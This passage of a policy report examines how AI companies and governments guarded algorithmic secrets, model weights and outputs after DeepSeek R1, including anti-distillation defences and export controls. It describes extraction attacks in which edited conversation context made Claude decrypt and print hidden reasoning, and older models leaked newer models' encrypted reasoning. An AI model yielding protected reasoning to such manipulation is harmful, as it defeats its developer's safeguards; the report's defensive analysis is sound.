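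DeepSeek also drew on existing work, though. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that it had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Meta was publishing its own models at the time, so he had a reason to credit openness. In UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, says that many of DeepSeek's techniques for saving computing were not new, but that combining them successfully was a remarkable feat.

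OpenAI had also given a large hint by announcing that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy kept rising with more compute, both in training and in answering. Every competitor then knew which experiment to run and that it was likely to work. They still had to figure out the rewards, the training problems and the sequence of stages, which is a lot of work but much less risky than searching for an approach that may not exist. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of a reasoning model as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

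The simplest explanation for R1 is therefore a skilled team, published research and a public demonstration that the idea worked. Better security at OpenAI would not have prevented any of these, since OpenAI could hardly sell o1 without showing that it reasoned. Secrecy would have mattered more before o1 was announced, four months before R1's publication. A thief who had learned the method in November 2023 would have had 14 months.

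This case may not be typical. The known examples make algorithmic secrets look more short-lived than they are, because secrets that nobody rediscovers stay unknown. A small change to the training process, for example, may leave no visible trace in the model's answers and could stay secret for years.

Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". It argues that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. This is reasonable evidence against secrets that give a very large advantage, but weaker evidence against secrets worth a factor of two, which would be consistent with a lag of several months.

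### A secret that may have mattered

Aschenbrenner gives a historical example of secrecy working. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, and his results suggested that graphite would be suitable for a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard urged him not to publish. Fermi called the idea absurd but eventually gave in. In early 1941, Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project had no published result to check his against and turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it.

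The Germans tried to find the answer independently and failed, which shows that rediscovery isn't automatic. But the secret lasted because very few people could do the experiment and a single mistake went uncorrected. By May 2025, several groups had reproduced R1-Zero's style of training on a small scale. The method is cheap enough to test that if one team draws the wrong conclusion, another will probably notice.

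### Why methods are harder to guard than files

At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a model's weights takes months. An algorithmic insight written as a few lines of code takes up about a kilobyte, so copying it takes a hundredth of a second. Limiting outgoing data can't prevent this without cutting off the network entirely, and even then a thief could memorize the code.

Weights can stay on a few well-guarded servers, but methods are in source code, documents, chat messages and slides, and in the heads of everyone who works with them. According to the indictment passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, copied text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which Google did not notice immediately.

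The 20 experts consulted for the RAND report in May 2025 rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in companies' staff and procedures as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture that nearly all language models use, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

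Competitors can also acquire algorithmic insights by hiring the researchers who have them. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model, offering them senior jobs. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers* points out that Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer although it already owned most of his research. Evidently the documents he left behind could not replace his expertise. Many leading Chinese researchers also trained at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which no company's security measures can prevent.

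The usual remedy is to tell fewer people. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each person who knows a secret has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at a given lab needed the details of any one breakthrough, which is why he thought the secrets could be defended. He added that quantitative trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

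Trading firms do have an easier task in one respect because, unlike AI companies, they don't sell the public a product that shows competitors what their methods can achieve.

### Amodei's remark and OpenAI's tents

Seven weeks after R1's release, Amodei asked the US government to help protect AI companies from industrial espionage. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that many algorithmic secrets were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and said they might be succeeding, but he gave no example. The amount is plausible, since a company that spends a billion dollars on training would save $100 million from a change that cuts the computing needed by 10%.

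OpenAI's response became public in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had overhauled its security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the story to several unnamed people close to OpenAI, and says the changes included stricter control of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The Decoder also reports biometric access controls and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection.

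The measure most relevant to methods was "information tenting", which let employees work on a project or discuss it only if they had clearance for it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI also hired a former security chief from the data company Palantir and put Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, on its board.

R1 only partly explains these changes. OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024, and DeepSeek's release accelerated the work, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied acting in response to competition. Even before R1, OpenAI restricted who could know about o1 while developing it, as Gülen (2025) describes in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, but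 these restrictions did not stop DeepSeek from finding its own method.

The measures also don't fit OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek very well, because the complaint was about distillation. Preventing engineers from discussing their projects with colleagues doesn't stop distillation. It would help against spies and careless employees, which are real dangers, but R1 is not known to have involved either.

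### What the law protects

American companies can also sue, or ask prosecutors to act, when somebody steals a method that counts as a trade secret. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law-review article, a valuable and little-known method qualifies only if its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret and others can't readily work it out.

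This gives a company a legal reason to restrict access even if it isn't worried about spies, because a method it didn't protect might not count as secret. But the law offers little protection against the kind of loss that R1 represents. Once DeepSeek had published its methods, nobody could claim the contents of that paper as a trade secret, even if OpenAI had discovered the same things a year earlier.

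### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. These are some of the measures:

| Level | Examples of what a developer would do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | ordinary good security, telling people only what they need to know |
| 3 | formal compartments, a programme against insider threats, separated networks |
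| 4 | encryption between compartments, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere, false information planted to identify leakers, strict travel rules |
| 5 | work only at approved secure sites, nobody in more than one top compartment, living quarters on site |

The last two levels would change how research is done. A researcher who knows about both data and architecture may see a connection that two people in separate compartments would miss, but level 5 forbids one person from knowing about both for the most sensitive work. OpenAI's milder system already frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM. The RAND experts disagreed most about measures that would place a heavy burden on research. They mostly agreed that the burden was heavy and that the measures were necessary against the strongest attackers, but not on whether the added security justified the burden. Only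 one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the people who would bear the burden had little say in the discussion.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security might slow research by 10%, but argues that the United States would still be better off keeping its secrets at 90% speed than having everything stolen at full speed. The argument is stronger for a rival that can only copy, because it has to slow down when the leader does. It is weaker for a rival with its own research, which keeps its pace while the leader gives up 1.2 months of progress a year. If secrecy keeps such a rival four months further behind than theft would have left it, the slowdown cancels that gain after 40 months.

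R1 suggests that DeepSeek is at least partly the second kind of rival. *The Stanford Review* argues that this is now true of Chinese AI in general, and that guarding secrets is therefore no longer enough. At ICLR, a leading AI conference, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021, but by 2025 the numbers were almost equal. Conference papers are an imperfect measure, since the leading American companies no longer publish their best work, but they show that many people in China can find new methods.

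Secrecy between companies also costs everybody, because several teams spend money solving the same problem. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances, so the secrecy began before R1. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes its growth to commercial interests, and suggests that governments and developers may also have to restrict the publication of high-risk methods. One result of the secrecy is that students and academics increasingly learn from Chinese work. According to *The Stanford Review*, students in one of Stanford's most popular AI courses could use only Alibaba's models for their final projects.

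### Has the emphasis moved?

R1 broadened concern to include algorithmic insights more than it shifted concern away from weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed their security levels for insights to supplement those for weights, and they expect a company to secure its models first. This order has a technical basis, since someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods used to make them, so neglecting the weights also exposes some of the methods. RAND allows for different priorities, such as level 4 for weights and only level 2 for insights if a company thinks spies are mainly after the weights.

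OpenAI's changes also covered both weights and algorithmic insights. The Decoder describes the offline rule as a way to protect weights, while the tents protect ideas. Anthropic's most detailed published commitments are still about weights, although Amodei had talked about algorithmic secrets only two months before the company activated those commitments.

Research on protecting algorithmic insights has grown from almost nothing but is still thin. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* said the subject was probably more neglected than weight security. Its list of open questions includes how the Manhattan Project kept its secrets and how governments stop former spies from defecting. A year later, *AI Integrity* (2026) still described the field as "significantly underdeveloped".

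*AI Integrity* also gives a reason for secrecy that would hold even if the US had no lead over China. Developers filter training data partly to keep out text planted to corrupt the model, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can write text that gets past it. The paper therefore recommends dividing the work so that, for example, the people who detect spam don't know how their colleagues look for hidden messages.

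## How did US developers restrict access to their models?

A developer can keep its weights from everyone outside the company because no customer needs a copy. It can't withhold the model's answers in the same way, because it earns money by selling them, and anyone who buys them can train another model on them. Refusing suspicious customers also reduces revenue. Anthropic says it has refused trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million.

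American developers have tried to limit how much others can train on their models' answers, rather than prevent it entirely. They adopted most of their measures in response to the accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Some measures restrict who can buy access to the models, while others make the answers less useful for training.

### Bans by country and ownership

By February 2026, Anthropic did not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Without the rule on subsidiaries, a Chinese company could buy access through a foreign office. OpenAI's API was already hard to reach from mainland China when DeepSeek was testing R1.

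A ban of this kind blocks everyone in a country, though most of them aren't training a model. It also works only if the developer knows where a request comes from. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that get around these restrictions and make requests hard to trace. Anthropic found one reseller that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts when they were banned, and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

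Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who notes that students and professors also use the grey market to try the best AI tools. Qian thinks the claim that all these accounts serve systematic distillation is probably overblown. If she is right, the number of fraudulent accounts is a poor measure of how much distillation there is.

A ban can also fail without any hacking. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Because the accounts are legitimate, the American company sees only an ordinary customer.

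### Identity checks

Developers can also check who is opening an account. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because these were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small companies now have to do more to prove who they are.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts, but they work less well when a real customer shares an account with others. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

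### Hiding the reasoning

By February 2026, companies that sell reasoning models normally hid the chain of thought, as OpenAI had done with o1, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). As a result, even honest users can't see where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed.

Collectors have tried to recover the reasoning by asking the model for it, as DeepSeek did with Claude. They may also ask the model to criticise reasoning they supply or to explain a grade. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people also make these requests for harmless reasons, which makes collectors hard to detect.

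OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much a rival loses by not seeing a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some of the training data included the stronger model's exact reasoning, while the rest contained only the final answers, reasoning summaries and use of software tools that a customer can normally see.

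After fine-tuning, the student model trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the other student. After a further round of reinforcement learning, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it stayed ahead only with the most computing power OpenAI tried, and the other did better when both had less.

OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning may limit the spread of hacking ability. That seems right for rivals that can only imitate its models. But the study suggests that a company like DeepSeek, which can do its own reinforcement learning, could get much of the benefit from the answers and summaries that OpenAI has to keep selling.

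### Detecting collectors

A prompt meant to collect training data often looks harmless by itself. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The pattern became visible when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. By February 2026, Anthropic had built classifiers to flag suspicious traffic and tools to find accounts acting together.

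Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies' September 2026 advisory lists other signs, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and sudden changes in identifying data. The agencies want developers to look closely at individual subscriptions whose usage matches that of a whole company.

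Collectors can avoid some of these signs by using more accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning through more than 4,000 accounts. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot, over ten days, relayed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The averages are quite low:

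| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese companies, reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot, ten days, reported by Anthropic in September 2026 | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, July 2026 | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

These campaigns differed in length and purpose, so the table doesn't prove that collectors are sending fewer requests per account than before. But an account that sends four requests, or 56 in ten days, will not stand out by volume. The developer has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that Anthropic found in DeepSeek's case.

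OpenAI stopped the July campaign. It began at a low volume on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July, and was over by 28 July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at its core, but it wasn't sure that a single actor had run all of it and said the attempts may not have succeeded.

Detection also catches innocent people. Anthropic says its newest classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, meaning that it flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. This sounds negligible, but it matters how rare real attempts are. If a share *q* of all requests are attempts at extraction, and the classifier catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flagged requests that are real attempts is:

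$$\frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)f}$$

Suppose that *f* is 0.1% and the classifier catches 99% of real attempts:

- If one request in 100 is an attempt, 91% of the flagged requests are real attempts.
- If one in 1,000 is, the figure is 50%.
- If one in 10,000 is, it falls to 9%, and ten of every eleven flagged requests come from innocent customers.

A developer can improve on this by waiting for several suspicious requests from the same group of accounts before it acts. How long it should wait depends on how severe the penalty is for a wrongly flagged customer.

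### Altered answers and the US agencies' advice

Hsiao (2026) writes in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the NSA, CISA and FBI want developers to treat a model's outputs as a way company secrets can leak. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter answers, without telling the user, when they are highly confident that a request is malicious distillation.

For suspected campaigns, according to Help Net Security, developers could vary the responses, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes or make the style inconsistent. They could also switch customers to a weaker model without telling them. The advisory reserves deliberate changes to the responses for confirmed cases.

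This should work because a student model learns from whatever is consistent across many examples, so it has less to imitate if the teacher solves similar problems differently each time. Secrecy also helps, since a banned collector knows to open a new account, while one who receives poor data may keep paying for it. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge that Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

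A customer who is wrongly flagged may have no such checks. He gets worse answers and has no reason to appeal, because he doesn't know he was flagged.

Anthropic had already tried something similar and apologised for it. When it launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that could weaken its answers to some requests. WinBuzzer (2026) describes them as protection against distillation, but they seem to have had a wider purpose, because an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they also stopped foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

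The loss of access angered researchers. Fortune reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" and called Anthropic "anti-science". The critics also included AI safety experts who usually side with the company.

In an explanation reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. It said invisible safeguards could be narrower, which allowed a faster release with very few false positives. Anthropic now considered this "the wrong tradeoff". From then on, it would visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

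Three months later, the agencies recommended secretly switching suspected collectors to weaker models. Their proposal is more narrowly targeted than Anthropic's safeguards were, but it has the same drawback for users suspected by mistake. Customers whose accounts were never degraded could also start to doubt that they are getting the model they paid for.

### The tracking code in Claude Code

Anthropic had also hidden code in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to track where users were. By the summer of 2026, it had removed the code after critics said the tracking invaded everyone's privacy, according to Thorbecke.

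Such code might have helped enforce the ban on use in China, since a reseller can hide where a request came from. But Claude Code runs on programmers' own computers, often alongside their employers' private source code, so programmers have good reason to object to hidden functions in it.

The Chinese government used the episode to warn that Claude Code posed a serious threat, even though Anthropic already barred its use in China. Anthropic annoyed legitimate customers, gave Beijing an argument against American software, and lost the tracking. A disclosed location check would probably have been easier to evade but would not have caused such a scandal.

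### Sharing signals between companies

A collector banned by one company can move to another, and may already be using several. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI passed its findings about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and to government information-sharing channels. The US agencies want more sharing between companies, which ExecutiveGov (2026) lists among the advisory's three immediate steps, along with better detection and altered answers.

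Sharing is useful because each company sees only part of a campaign, and it had already helped Anthropic attribute some of the distillation it found. Sharing also poses some risk to honest users, because other companies may act on one company's mistake about them.

Distillers can still turn to whichever seller has the weakest defences. Customers can buy American models through cloud platforms as well as from their developers, and Tom's Hardware reported after the July campaign that OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted versions up to the standard of its own service. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic asked other developers and cloud platforms to match its defences because distillation would otherwise move to services without them.

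### Preserved thinking

Anthropic announced its most extensive changes on 12 October 2026, some of which it had introduced weeks earlier. The best documented change, "preserved thinking", fixes a weakness in how Anthropic had hidden Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude reasons before it answers, and that the API returns this reasoning to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer can't read the block, but their program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can pick up its earlier reasoning. The weakness was that somebody could edit the part of the conversation that came before the block and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

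The API now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, tools and standing instructions that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. Developers can have the API delete the block instead, in which case Claude answers without its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic at first applied the check only to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse. The check covers accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Claude Fable 5.1 and three other recent models, and every API account on the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

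Many legitimate programs edit earlier parts of a conversation, most often to summarise a long exchange and save space, and developers may have to rewrite these programs. Deleting the blocks avoids the error but can considerably increase the number of tokens Claude generates, which the customer pays for. Leaving the conversation unchanged, however, lets the API reuse text it has already processed, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

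Anthropic added several related protections. On some models, only the account that created a thinking block, or one linked to it, can use the block. This makes it harder for a banned collector to continue saved conversations under a new name, and it protects private information if a conversation leaks. Older Claude models can also no longer read the reasoning of newer ones, which closes a gap that outside researchers had demonstrated in July. They found that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a weaker model would write out the encrypted reasoning of a stronger model from the same company in plain text.

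Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company considers this "roughly as robust" as its protection against helping people build bioweapons. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. Repeated extraction attempts therefore cost money even when they fail, but so do honest requests blocked by mistake, which makes the policy more questionable if real attempts are rare.

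### Did the defences reduce distillation?

OpenAI and Microsoft were banning suspected accounts in early 2025, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, but a year later OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek's efforts were continuing. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that, by OpenAI's account, the attacks on its models were designed to recreate the whole process of training a model, which is more ambitious than collecting answers.

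Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that during 2026 OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. The increase could mean more distillation, better detection or both.

The results from autumn 2026 look much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the new methods cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers collected by around 90 to 99%.

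A reduction of this size could still leave a useful amount of reasoning. The three campaigns Anthropic reported in February involved 16 million exchanges. If a similar number of exchanges all contained reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 1.6 million, twice the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its small distilled models. A 99% cut would leave 160,000, a fifth of what DeepSeek used. Anthropic's range is too wide to show whether the remaining amount would be more or less than DeepSeek used.

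Anthropic made these measurements on its own service. KultureGeek notes that they are not an independent audit and can't show whether collectors have moved to other providers. They also don't show that collectors get fewer final answers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic also admits it doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

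OpenAI made similar changes in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released on 17 November. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese technology site's account of the company's post, these models also tie their hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. OpenAI tested the changes with six AI models that attacked the system and adapted to its responses. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, from that, the average number of attempts per success:

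| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts per success, before | Attempts per success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | about 2 | 500 |
| from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 4 | about 110 |

A collector making four requests per account, the rate in the July campaign, would need about 125 accounts to recover one piece of earlier reasoning. This would make large-scale extraction impractical if each attempt were independent, but somebody who finds an attack that works can repeat it until OpenAI notices. The results are impressive, but OpenAI designed both the defences and the test.

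The best evidence of an effect on Chinese developers is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two unnamed people said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

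The report presents this as showing that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have slowed Chinese AI development. One anonymous source who said "partly" is weak evidence for that conclusion. GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the 750-billion-weight model behind its predecessor, and a much larger model can easily be late for ordinary technical reasons. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

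A US rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. It came too late to be an obvious cause of earlier training problems, though uncertainty about access could have started before the rule took effect. The source who blamed the safeguards expected the chip rule to cause the next delay, pushing the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power.

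Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets the model match others that have two to three trillion weights. If independent tests confirm this, better engineering will have made up for at least some of what Z.AI lost, and restrictions on API accounts cannot prevent such engineering.

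## What did governments do in response?

AI companies can close accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but only governments can control exports, blacklist foreign companies and ban products from official use. Since R1, the US government has taken or considered all of these measures, mostly to protect chips, model outputs and its own staff. It has done much less to prevent the theft of weights. An export control on the weights of the most capable closed models already existed when R1 came out, but the government never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

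Of the ten measures in this table, only the first two concern weights:

| Date | Measure | What it protects | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | export control on closed weights (AI Diffusion Rule) | weights | never enforced, removed 19 November 2026 |
| June 2026 | government help with AI companies' security (NSPM-11) | weights, data centres | signed, voluntary for companies |
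| January 2026 | case-by-case review of some chip exports to China | chips | final rule, looser than before |
| November 2026 | limit on Chinese companies' use of US chips abroad | chips | in force since 19 November 2026 |
| April 2026 | Kratsios memo on distillation | outputs | commitments, no penalties |
| April 2026 | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | outputs | approved by a House committee |
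| by June 2026 | blacklisting of DeepSeek | US technology in general | considered but not carried out |
| January 2025 | US Navy ban on using DeepSeek | users | announced January 2025 |
| October 2026 | China FIREWALL Act | users | introduced in the House |
| 2026 | section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | users | not law by mid-October 2026 |

### The export control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before R1 came out. The bureau had restricted chips since October 2022, and the framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a new control on model weights.

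Under the rule, a company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training the model had taken at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The bureau used this count as a proxy for capability because models trained with more computing usually perform better. Pre-training V3 took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, based on a rough estimate of six operations per active weight for each token. If an American company had built R1 and kept it closed, it could have sent the weights anywhere without a licence under this rule.

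The bureau intended to refuse most licences for models above the threshold. Companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could send weights to most destinations, but not China, without a licence if the recipient met certain security conditions.

Anyone could publish weights without a licence. The bureau judged that open weights did more good than harm for the time being, because they let small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation software.

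The bureau also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. It reasoned that people with hostile aims could download the open model, so they would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a worse closed one. The exemption therefore depended on the marginal value of theft, or how much a thief would gain over what he could already download.

Let *C* be the number of operations used to train a closed model, and *C*<sub>open</sub> the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The company needed a licence if:

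$$C \geq \max\left(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}}\right)$$

The threshold could therefore never fall below $10^{26}$, but it could rise. Suppose that matching the best open model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A closed model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ would be exempt, and one trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ would not. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes this in *The Parting Blow* as a scale that floats upwards as developers publish better models.

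R1 soon exposed a weakness in this test. The bureau explained the exemption in terms of capability, but the regulation compares numbers of operations, and an efficient open model can be as capable as models trained with many more operations. If an American company had spent $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations on a closed model slightly worse than R1, nobody would have had much reason to steal it, so by the bureau's reasoning it should have been exempt. But DeepSeek had pre-trained R1's base model with a sixtieth of that computing, so on a literal reading *C*<sub>open</sub> was far below $10^{26}$ and the company would still have needed a licence. The bureau could have read "needed" more generously, as what a typical developer would need, but it withdrew the rule before the question came up in practice.

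The test was also all-or-nothing. A closed model barely better than the best open one got the same protection as one far ahead, though the weaker model would have been worth much less to a thief. The bureau also wanted to judge capability by an aggregate of common benchmarks, which can hide large differences between skills. In CAISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics but well behind it at hacking. An aggregate with enough mathematics would have exempted Opus 4.6, even though a hacker would still have wanted to steal it.

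A more basic limitation is that people who steal weights don't apply for export licences, so a control like this one protects against theft only indirectly, by keeping weights out of poorly guarded places. The bureau attached its security conditions to weights that companies sent abroad, so a developer that kept its weights on American servers took on no new duties. The bureau also deliberately left API access unrestricted, so the rule would not have prevented distillation.

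The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US controls. A Chinese company could avoid this provision by publishing its weights, as DeepSeek did five days later.

Companies never had to comply with any of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. The department told its export officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

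The formal repeal took another 18 months. It came in a rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule deletes the control on weights. The rule does not replace that control, and its new requirements cover only chips and the computing they provide.

Ending the old control probably does little harm to security. The control would not have stopped a break-in at an American company, and the bureau had noted that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves anyway.

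### Voluntary help with security

RAND wrote in 2024 that its highest security level would probably require help from the national security community. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 directed agencies to give AI developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The Trump administration offered further help on 5 June 2026 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to Mondaq, the memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until 3 October (120 days) to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies can share intelligence about threats, run joint exercises in which experts attack a company's systems, help vet staff, and help protect data centres against hackers and physical intruders. The memorandum also calls for plans for high-security AI computing facilities.

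Vetting could be the most useful part. A company can check an applicant's references, but it has little chance of discovering that the applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. In the forecast, Dean had given insiders as the main reason for rating the leading startups' security so low.

But the memorandum is addressed to cabinet members and the heads of agencies, and it doesn't oblige any developer to accept their help. RAND's top security levels are expensive and would slow research, so a company worried about its competitors has a good reason to decline the most burdensome measures. Much of the harm from a stolen hacking model would fall on people outside the company, which weakens the case for leaving the decision to the company.

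Weight security was also a secondary purpose of Trump's AI memorandum to national security agencies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an effort to speed up military and intelligence agencies' use of AI while protecting the systems from foreign theft and manipulation. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* mentions distillation as one of the threats and says the memorandum replaces Biden's.

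Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the order sets up a framework, also voluntary, for deploying frontier models securely, and that protecting American intellectual property from theft is one of the administration's broader aims.

### Did R1 show that chip controls fail?

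The United States began restricting chip exports in October 2022, partly to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI. R1 intensified debate over these controls. The argument that they had failed was that a Chinese company released a model close to o1 a little over two years after they began.

The chips DeepSeek used weaken this case. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the original rules. The bureau changed its criteria in 2023, and by January 2025 it controlled any data-centre chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is based on computing speed. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so its TPP is also about 16,000, more than three times the limit.

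R1 is therefore evidence that the first version of the controls had a loophole, which the bureau closed more than a year before R1 came out. It provides little evidence about how well the later version worked, since DeepSeek presumably bought its H800s while Nvidia could still sell them to China.

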